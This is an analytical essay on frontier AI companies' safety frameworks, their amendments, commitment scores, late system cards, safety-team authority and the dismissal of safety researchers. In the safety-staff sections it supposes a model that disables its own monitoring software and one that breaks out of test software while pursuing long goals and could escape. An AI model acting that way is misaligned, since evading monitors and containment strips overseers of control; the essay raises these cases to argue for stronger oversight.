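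A low score partly reflects the standard used. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and one of them, Siméon Campos, also led the paper that supplied the benchmark. They acknowledged that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. The peer ceiling partly addresses this objection because it counts only commitments that at least one AI company has already made.

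The wording matters more than the ranking for judging whether companies follow through. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A company can't visibly break a promise to consider something, so vague wording protects it from the charge of policy–practice decoupling. A developer with a detailed framework of specific promises may therefore have more documented breaches than one with an empty framework, even if it takes more care.

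Stelling and colleagues cautioned that written commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that their criteria test whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. They concluded that current frameworks may be more useful to companies for their own learning than to outsiders for holding them to account. These limits matter more because some governments now rely on the frameworks in law.

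### What an amendment can reveal

Developers should revise their frameworks because they know far more about dangerous capabilities than they did in 2023. A company that never changed its thresholds would be keeping rules it knew to be wrong. But revising a framework is also the easiest way for a company to avoid breaking a commitment, since it can change the commitment first.

The timing of a change to a safety policy helps distinguish substantive reform from ceremonial compliance. A company with a ceremonial policy has little reason to loosen a limit until the limit is about to constrain it. However, companies also learn most about a threshold as their models approach it, so an honest correction may come at the same time. An outsider can check whether the company could have given the same reason for the change a year earlier, and whether it also tightened any limits that were burdensome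 to tighten.

The table compares the main revisions at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Revision | Loosened | Tightened | Was a limit about to apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Dropped persuasion; moved nuclear risks and self-replication to a research list; gave safety drills lower priority; replaced a maximum risk score with a judgment | Separate limits on AI self-improvement; written reports on capabilities and safeguards; a list of security controls | Yes: three months later OpenAI treated a model as High in biology for the first time |
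| OpenAI, announced August 2026 | Unclear from the announcement | Monitoring became mandatory for the most capable training runs | Yes: 11 days earlier OpenAI had said that Astra might be Critical |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full testing at least every six months instead of three; the ability to self-replicate no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically | A new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | The three-month testing rule was already in force |
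| Anthropic, May 2025 | Removed sophisticated insiders from the threats a security standard must stop | Nothing | Yes: Anthropic first applied the standard eight days later |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause; turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry | Regular risk reports; public goals; outside review of some reports | Nine months later Anthropic determined that it had met its AI research threshold |
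| Anthropic, April to July 2026 | Ruled out one way of meeting the AI research threshold; stopped giving all regular staff the unredacted risk reports | Trustees can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers; Anthropic must disclose redactions | Yes: four months after the last change Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold |

### OpenAI's revisions

Under OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, the company tested each model again after adding safeguards and could release it only if its risk score was medium or lower. In 2025 OpenAI called this method flawed and replaced the score with a judgment on whether the safeguards are sufficient. The criticism was reasonable, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score low on a test even though a determined user can still get around the refusals. But outsiders can check a score against a limit far more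 easily than they can check a judgment.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had removed persuasion, a category that covered mass manipulation and disinformation, from the framework. OpenAI argued that persuasion needs society-wide solutions and falls outside its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would deal with the risk through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. OpenAI's models had been rated medium for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have blocked a release.

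Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the list of changes left out another loosening. OpenAI had dropped its promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models, which are given extra training for a particular purpose, unless it planned to release the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. The revision also followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety testing. According to The Decoder, Johannes Heidecke, who was responsible for preparedness at OpenAI, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

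OpenAI announced the next rewrite of its Preparedness Framework on August 18, 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI said most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. As recently as May, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of its approach when it published a separate document on legal requirements.

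OpenAI tightened its practice before it relaxed its rules, by requiring monitoring that adds about 20 percent to the computing cost, so the timing is less suspicious than if it had only relaxed them. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, could continue. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify these practices, so a model had reached Critical before OpenAI finished its new rules.

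On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to deployment. The description is useful, but it does not commit the company to keeping those safeguards. Outsiders can judge the rewrite by what replaces the halt clause. The new version would be stronger than the 2025 text if it stops training until safeguards have passed a stated test, and weaker if it only calls for a review, however detailed the rest is.

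### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic made a small change to its policy in May 2025, as it prepared to apply its third level of security, ASL-3, for the first time. It removed two groups from the threats that this level must stop: sophisticated insiders, and employees working for a foreign state. The previous version had explicitly excluded only the highly sophisticated members of the second group. Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, than through theft by an employee. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it months earlier, rather than just before it would have had to defend against these people.

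The February 2026 rewrite went much further. In earlier versions, PC Gamer noted, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer stops and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Semafor, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

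In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some of them concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything. GovAI, an AI governance research center, took a milder view in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, pointing out that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards.

GovAI's point helps in judging the risk today, while the critics' point helps in judging how much the next promise is worth. The fear of losing ground to less careful competitors was as foreseeable in 2023 as in 2026, so Anthropic either had not thought it through or had not expected the commitment to become so hard to keep. Anthropic could also have made a narrower change. OpenAI's 2025 framework kept its commitment to halt but added an exception for when a competitor is reckless, provided that OpenAI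 publicly admits to using it.

Anthropic retained two conditional commitments to delay. One applies if it is clearly ahead in developing a highly capable model, and the other if every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures. Both depend on what Anthropic concludes about its competitors, and it warned that it will often lack the information to be sure.

For these commitments, "highly capable" means a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make three times better use of it, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, they would make two years of progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

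In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold would not be met if AI only kept progress from slowing. If AI tools kept the yearly gain at ninefold when it would otherwise have fallen to threefold, AI would be contributing a great deal, but the overall pace would not have risen. Anthropic argued that the threshold is meant to identify runaway acceleration, not a steady pace. Even so, the clarification reduced the range of situations that would meet the threshold.

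Four months after redefining the threshold, Anthropic said it had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company made this determination in a securities filing on November 10, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the filing concerns the company's overall progress. If Anthropic had redefined the threshold to avoid reaching it, it probably would not have announced so soon that it had reached it.

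Under the current policy, meeting the threshold does not by itself require a pause, but it does require an outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. Yet on November 30, nine months after dropping its written commitment to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Someone who had read only the policy would have thought this unlikely.

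The pause is better evidence of commitment than the old clause was, because it costs Anthropic sales. But chief executive Dario Amodei announced it in an essay, and on December 2 the July version of the policy was still in force on Anthropic's website. No new rule sets how long the pause must last or what has to improve before it ends. Some police agencies similarly kept their practices out of written policy, which left them free to drop them.

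Anthropic makes amendments to its safety policy easy to follow. It publishes marked-up copies of recent versions, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists the policy changes since the previous report. The board must approve each amendment after consulting the trustees, and an outside firm must check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. That review checks compliance, not outcomes, so it could find a skipped step but not a badly chosen test.

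### Scores for keeping promises

Frameworks and their amendments show what companies have promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* tested whether companies kept the eight commitments of 2023, using 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points, and Apple scored lowest, with four. The average was 53 percent.

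Companies did worst on protecting model weights. A thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards, so this is among the most important of the eight commitments. The three indicators were cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on who has access. The 16 companies together earned 8 of 48 possible points, an average of 17 percent, and 11 scored zero.

The 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights, because the researchers gave a zero both when a company had done nothing and when it had published nothing. The researchers acknowledged that companies may have good reasons to keep quiet about security, and that the commitment suited some signatories poorly because those companies mostly do not develop models.

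The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has campaigned for a halt to the most advanced AI development, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts grades companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent catastrophe from AI more capable than humans.

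The index covers much more than written policy, and its experts can weigh evidence that a yes-or-no rubric would miss. But another panel might grade differently, and companies could cite the institute's campaigning as a reason to dismiss a bad grade. The same three companies rank highest in both the index and the White House study, perhaps because they are more careful or because they employ more people to write about safety.

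Suppose one developer lets only 20 employees handle its model weights, watches for unusual copying and publishes nothing about either measure. Another publishes a web page about an insider-threat program that has no staff. On the three indicators for model weights, the first developer would score zero and the second would get at least one point. Public self-assessments can widen this gap. Before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) published an update on its progress on earlier commitments. Such an update helps readers, but it also provides evidence that counts toward a disclosure score, whether or not the work behind it is good.

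### Late and missing system cards

Anthropic has met at least one public goal with a deadline. In February 2026, it set a deadline of January 1, 2027 for finding jailbreaks in its defenses against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It said it was only moderately confident that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal on October 6, after comparing its automated system with the results of several months of paid outside testing. Anthropic assessed its own work, but anyone could have seen if it had missed the deadline.

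System cards allow a similar test at several companies, because both the launch and the card are dated. In April 2025 OpenAI promised to keep publishing its safety findings with each frontier model release. Earlier that week it had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In the promise, OpenAI listed its research agent, deep research, among past examples of good practice, although the agent's system card had come out about three weeks after launch.

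Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, and published a short model card 22 days later. Google had described the first release as experimental. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking a commitment it had made at an AI summit in Seoul. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and published a model card six weeks later. The company had also missed its own May deadline for a final safety framework.

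OpenAI called one model "not a frontier model" and Google called one "experimental" to explain why the usual practice of publishing a system or model card did not apply. Under OpenAI's framework, its own Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, so the company determines which models are covered. Outsiders should therefore check how a framework defines the models it covers before counting missing cards as breaches.

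A late card shows that the company disclosed its tests late, not that it skipped them. The delay still does harm because researchers cannot question the results before the public starts using the model, and journalists have usually stopped covering the release by the time the card appears.

### A better test of whether a reform worked

Another weakness of the scores is that they describe companies at one moment. A high score does not show that a commitment changed anything, since the company might have behaved the same way without it. The White House study recommended that companies publish what they did differently because of their commitments, but few would have a reason to admit that they had changed nothing.

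Outsiders can better estimate a reform's effect with difference-in-differences, the method from the study of bank risk committees, which compares the change at a developer that reformed with the change at others that did not. Suppose a developer promises to publish its system cards on time, and their average delay after launch falls from 20 days to 4, an improvement of 16 days. If the average delay at five other developers fell from 15 days to 5 over the same period, an improvement of 10 days, the reform can account for only about 6 of the 16 days.

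A developer could publish its cards on time by making them shorter, so a researcher should also count how many of the tests required by the company's framework appear in each card, and how many days outside testers had with the model before launch. It would also help to measure something the reform should not affect, such as how quickly the company publishes its technical manuals. If publication of the manuals sped up as much as publication of the cards, the company probably became better organized in general or hired more writers.

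Reforms usually follow a company's worst moments, so later improvement may not be due to the reform. A developer that has just had three bad launches will probably do better on the next one even if it changes nothing, because three bad launches in a row are unusual. Researchers can reduce this problem by using several years of earlier launches as the baseline. The best comparison is with a developer that also had a serious incident but announced no reform.

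Competitors may also copy the reform. If every developer starts publishing on time after one company's scandal, comparing that company with its competitors will show no effect, even if the reform changed the whole industry. A researcher would have to record when each competitor changed its practice and why.

The small number of developers is a more serious limit. If one of six companies reforms, it has a one-in-six chance, about 17 percent, of showing the largest improvement by luck alone, so no single reform can give strong statistical evidence by this method. Two reforms at different companies, each followed by the largest improvement of the six, would be more convincing, since luck would produce that result only about 3 percent of the time. Researchers would need to choose their measures before seeing the results and save each system card on the day it appears, because developers sometimes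 revise the cards later.

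## Safety staff: authority, resources and the freedom to object

A safety framework has no effect until somebody runs the tests and tells a manager the results. Suppose a researcher finds, five days before launch, that a new model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. Her finding will have little effect if the company can launch without her team's agreement, or if the team has to ask the product group for the computing power to repeat the test. It will have even less if her manager's bonus depends on the launch, or if people who object tend to lose their jobs.

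AI developers announce the names of their safety teams and leaders, but they seldom publish a team's budget or explain who can overrule the team. Outsiders have to rely on news reports, former employees and research about similar teams.

### What AI ethics workers described

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Their employers ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands.

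The ethics workers rarely met open hostility, but engineers who said they were happy to help then ran out of time before the launch. Product teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when a reviewer could do little except delay its release. Product managers also controlled the money, so a reviewer who wanted a better dataset sometimes had to persuade them to pay for it. NASA's safety staff were in a similar position when they depended on the shuttle program for funds.

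Companies judged their teams by numbers such as revenue and monthly users, and ethics workers had no comparable number to offer. One intern had to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it. He never saw anyone produce such proof. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganizing, which cut him off from people who knew what earlier teams had tried.

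Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replies are too few to estimate how common this is, but a team that product managers have never heard of is unlikely to have much say over their launches.

A few interviewees described a stronger arrangement, in which their companies required an assessment at the start of each project and a committee had to approve any product that the assessment marked as sensitive. These interviewees usually viewed the system favorably, as a check that could catch problems the company might otherwise miss.

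Most interviewees worked on problems such as fairness. OpenAI and its competitors have since built teams for catastrophic risks, and those teams may have more influence. People who felt ignored may also have been more willing to talk. But the interviews show how a company can employ sincere safety staff, treat them politely, and still launch what it would have launched without them.

### What would happen if the office closed

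In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) propose a way to tell a symbolic ethics office from one with power. They examine the office's place in the organization rather than the company's intentions, which outsiders cannot observe. In their account, an office has power if it controls decisions or resources that other units need, so that closing it would seriously disrupt the company.

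They drew three conditions from an older theory of power inside organizations. The office must help the company cope with uncertainty, for example by influencing which risky systems it develops. It must have expertise that the company cannot easily get elsewhere. It must also be central, meaning other units depend on its work and would soon feel its absence.

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, announced in March 2019, is an example of an office without power. Its members were unpaid outsiders who would meet four times a year and make recommendations that Google's researchers could ignore. Products did not have to wait for the council's review, so none had to change when Google dissolved it after nine days because of objections to its membership.

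If an AI developer closed a team that must sign off on each release, releases would stop until someone replaced it, but product managers could carry on without delay if the team only wrote advice. Outsiders can sometimes see this when a safety leader leaves. If the company launches two large models before appointing a successor, the post probably had little control over launches.

The test works less well for research teams. A company could disband a team studying how to control AI systems that may exist in five years without delaying any product, even if that team's work were the most valuable in the company. Authority also doesn't prevent means–ends decoupling, because a team that can block every launch may still rely on the wrong safety evaluation.

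### Putting someone in charge

Better statistical evidence comes from companies' efforts to diversify their management. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) combined a survey of employment practices at 708 American workplaces with the workforce figures they reported to the federal government between 1971 and 2002. Because workplaces adopted different programs in different years, the researchers could estimate what changed after each one.

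After a workplace set up a committee responsible for diversity, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by 19 percent, a black woman by 27 percent, and a black man by 12 percent. Appointing full-time diversity staff raised the odds by 11, 13 and 14 percent, respectively. Training meant to reduce managers' bias was among the least effective programs, although it worked better where the company had also put someone in charge of diversity.

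These are changes in odds, so a large percentage change can involve a small number of people. If 2 in 100 managers are black women, raising the odds by 27 percent makes it about 2.5 in 100.

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly concluded that managers with other targets will neglect a goal unless the company gives someone the responsibility, authority and expertise to pursue it. Sending every engineer on a safety course is therefore a weak response to an incident, as it was when Boeing counted completed courses. The developer would do better to name someone who must find out why the incident happened and report on whether the repair worked.

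The comparison has limits. Companies that appointed diversity staff may have become more committed to diversity at the same time, and that commitment may explain some of the improvement. A diversity committee can also measure its progress each year by counting managers from underrepresented groups, but a team trying to prevent a rare catastrophe cannot measure its success this way.

Dobbin and colleagues also found that banks with a chief risk officer held riskier derivatives, possibly because traders then monitored themselves less. Assigning responsibility may help when the person in charge can see what each department does, and may backfire when everyone else stops watching for problems. Neither study tested this explanation, but it suggests that a new safety chief should add to the checks engineers already make.

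### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised that over the next four years the team would get 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. Researchers cannot study large models without computing power, and product teams want the same chips, so keeping the promise would have left less for products.

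The size of the sacrifice depended on how people read the sentence. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and the amount tripled each year, for a total of 4,000 over four years.

| What the promise might mean | Units over four years | Share of all computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of the first year's supply, spread over four years | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 percent of the first year's supply, every year | 80 | 2% |
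| 20 percent of everything, every year | 800 | 20% |

The most generous reading gives the team 40 times as much as the least generous one. Many people remembered only the "20 percent".

In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He also wrote, in a line quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had much more to do. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, although its use never came close to 20 percent.

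Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI never published figures that would settle the matter. The team also lasted less than one of the four years, so OpenAI could have intended to supply most of the computing power later, but the team no longer exists to receive it. The promise would have been far easier to check if OpenAI had specified a minimum share for each quarter and published the amount used.

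### The 2026 reorganizations at OpenAI

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026 as the company put its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. According to The Next Web, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

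Chen's reasoning is sound but incomplete. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted exactly this, because reviews just before a launch came too late. But the head of safety now reports to Glaese, who also has to get research finished. If safety and research conflict, she has to rule against part of her own organization whichever way she decides.

A dispute followed in August over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed safeguards. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, soon after disclosing the break-in at Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity, and the team's leader,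 Dylan Scandinaro, had moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. OpenAI described the change as streamlining.

OpenAI denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own article.

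The two accounts describe much the same arrangement but disagree about whether people who work on separate subjects under one head of safety still form a team. Outsiders have more need to know whether anyone combines these people's findings and can stop a model because of them. OpenAI helped by naming Jain, since regulators and journalists now know whom to ask, but it did not say what she could do if Glaese or Chen disagreed with her.

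At least some work on assessing catastrophic risks appears to have survived the reported breakup. The Next Web pointed out that in early August, days after the breakup was reported, OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, because the model's hacking abilities appeared to have reached the Critical threshold. Much of the testing may have taken place before the reorganization, however. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reported in August that the company was shifting resources toward safety. Without figures for staff or computing power, outsiders cannot tell how large that shift was.

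OpenAI's Preparedness team has changed leaders often. Aleksander Mądry set it up in 2023, and OpenAI reassigned him the following year, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the role within a year. In December 2025 the company was advertising for a new head, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026 and held the post for about five months. A leader needs time to learn which test results to distrust and which managers will listen, so this turnover would weaken a team even if it kept its name.

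Lists of OpenAI's closed safety teams can also mislead, because the teams did very different work.

| Team | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI much smarter than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after both leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on preparing for AI as capable as people at most work | It ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
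| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's stated mission | OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and designing safeguards | OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether it still exists |

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had seven employees, all of whom moved to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Closing the team probably affected the safety of OpenAI's models less than losing one experienced person from Preparedness would have.

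### When spreading the work helps

Safety staff both build safeguards and judge whether they are good enough. They build better safeguards when they work closely with the engineers training a model, because they can suggest changes before it is too late to make them and hear about odd behavior in casual conversation. The Next Web noted that a central team, by contrast, can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them.

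People outside a product team can judge its safety measures more reliably. Someone who spent four months building a filter, and whose manager wants to launch, is badly placed to say that it does not work. Boeing's inspectors had this problem when managers influenced their pay. A developer can spread its safety engineers across product teams and still keep a small central group that sets the tests, controls its own computing power and can block any release.

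Without a central group, a developer may miss a danger that spans several subjects. Suppose the cybersecurity lead finds that a model can break out of some test software, but judges the risk moderate because the model rarely tries. The self-improvement lead finds that the model has begun to pursue goals for days at a time. A third researcher reports that its written reasoning is getting harder to follow. Each result may fall below the threshold for its own subject, but a model with all three traits could escape, and staff might not catch it. Somebody needs the time and the duty to consider the three results together.

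Other companies have also moved safety staff into other teams. Platformer reported in 2023 that Microsoft had moved most of its ethics and society team, which once had about 30 people, into product groups, and laid off the remaining seven a few months later. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased its investment in the field. But former members of the team said their job had been to turn that office's principles into product changes. Meta split up its Responsible AI team in 2023 and sent most of the staff to its generative AI group. In both cases, outsiders learned where the staff went but not whether they could still delay a product.

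Anthropic has a named officer responsible for its safety framework. Under the October 2024 version, this officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. He had more standing in the company than most safety managers, but also a larger stake in the success of its models. An arrangement that depends on one respected founder may stop working well if he leaves or changes his mind.

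### Why insiders matter

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed them. Employees exposed 17 percent of the cases that companies did not reveal themselves, and the media exposed 13 percent. Auditors exposed 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent, although detecting misconduct was part of their job.

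Employees come across the evidence in the course of their work, but they often suffer for using it. Of the employee whistleblowers the researchers could name, 82 percent said that they had lost their jobs, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Financial rewards seem to make a difference. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

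Uncovering safety problems at AI developers probably depends on insiders even more than uncovering accounting fraud does. A company that falsifies its accounts leaves invoices and bank records for an auditor to compare, but few people outside a developer could discover that managers had dropped a worrying test result. Employees also have less reason to speak up, because launching a model after weak tests may break no law and nobody pays a reward for reporting it.

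The same figures are a reason not to rely on insiders alone. Employees exposed about one in six of these frauds, so a company with no whistleblowers may still be hiding a lot of wrongdoing. The study covers only frauds that came to light, so it cannot show how many employees knew about others and kept quiet.

### Agreements not to criticize the company

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage it. Vox reported that people who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and was prepared to give up equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

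Altman said he had not known about the provision, that it embarrassed him, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and bore his signature. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms from its exit papers and told former employees it would not enforce the old ones, except where the agreement bound both sides.

This reform had a real effect, since people who had signed could now criticize the company without risking their savings, but it did not remove every restriction. In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter objecting to broad confidentiality agreements and asking for protection against retaliation (*OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, South China Morning Post). They wrote that the agreements allowed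 them to raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so and to raise safety concerns. That October, the company added a rule to its safety framework that these terms must not stop people from raising safety concerns publicly or disclosing that the terms exist. The written rule is more useful to employees than an apology because they can cite it later.

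### The firings of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

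OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (2026). It later said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, CBS News reports in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes it as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". OpenAI has not disclosed what each person did.

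On October 8, the researchers published their answer, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. The Information had published an article on concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. The researchers denied leaking those concerns to the publication and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared that the dismissals would frighten colleagues into silence and that OpenAI would use them to justify ending or limiting METR's access. They urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to keep its promise to let outside safety evaluators work inside it.

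Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked, after she no longer needed it. Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

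Both accounts could be largely true. Someone who works with an outside evaluator handles confidential material every day and may break a rule about it, and a company may enforce that rule strictly against people whose work has embarrassed it. A developer also has a legitimate need to control its secrets, particularly when its models can attack computer systems. OpenAI may be withholding details partly to protect itself in a lawsuit or to protect the three people's privacy, but outsiders cannot check its account without those details.

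The case is worrying because of who was fired. Outsiders could infer little if a large company fired three safety staff at random. But a company hostile to scrutiny is more likely than one that welcomes it to fire the main contact for an independent investigation a month after the investigators published a critical report. A company that welcomed scrutiny might also do this if the violations were serious, but it would have good reason to let someone independent confirm them.

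OpenAI could give the evidence in confidence to Zico Kolter's board committee and let the committee publish its conclusion. The committee could ask which written rule each person broke, whether OpenAI had dismissed others for the same conduct, and who started the investigation. Outsiders can also watch whether METR gets equal or better access after the next serious incident. If it does, the researchers' fear about that access will have proved wrong.

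Earlier dismissals were similar. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, said he was told that he would not have been fired if he had not sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI cited a leak, which Aschenbrenner said contained nothing confidential, and denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had fired a safety executive who had opposed its plans for erotic content in ChatGPT. According to KFGO, OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

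In 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

In each case the company gave a reason other than the person's objections. An outsider should expect this both from a company that punishes dissent, since few would admit it, and from one that dismissed people for ordinary misconduct. Several such disputes at one company are stronger evidence of retaliation than one, but not by as much as they seem, because newspapers report on a fired safety researcher because of the disagreement and ignore the many employees whom companies dismiss without one.

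### What departures and silence can show

A single departure is almost no evidence of whether a company takes safety seriously. Suppose a company that does loses 15 percent of its safety staff each year, and one that doesn't loses 25 percent. If each has a safety team of 40 people who decide independently whether to leave, both companies have a more than 99 percent chance of losing at least one person within a year. Nine departures would be about twice as likely at the company that doesn't take safety seriously. After seeing nine, someone who had thought a company was 40 percent likely to take safety seriously should lower that estimate to about 25 percent.

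Even nine departures need to be compared with departures elsewhere in the company. OpenAI's safety leaders left in 2026 during a wider turnover that included its chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported one source's view that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders before going public. If safety staff leave no faster than sales staff, their departures are better evidence about the company in general than about its attitude to safety. People may also leave together because a new company offered to hire the whole group.

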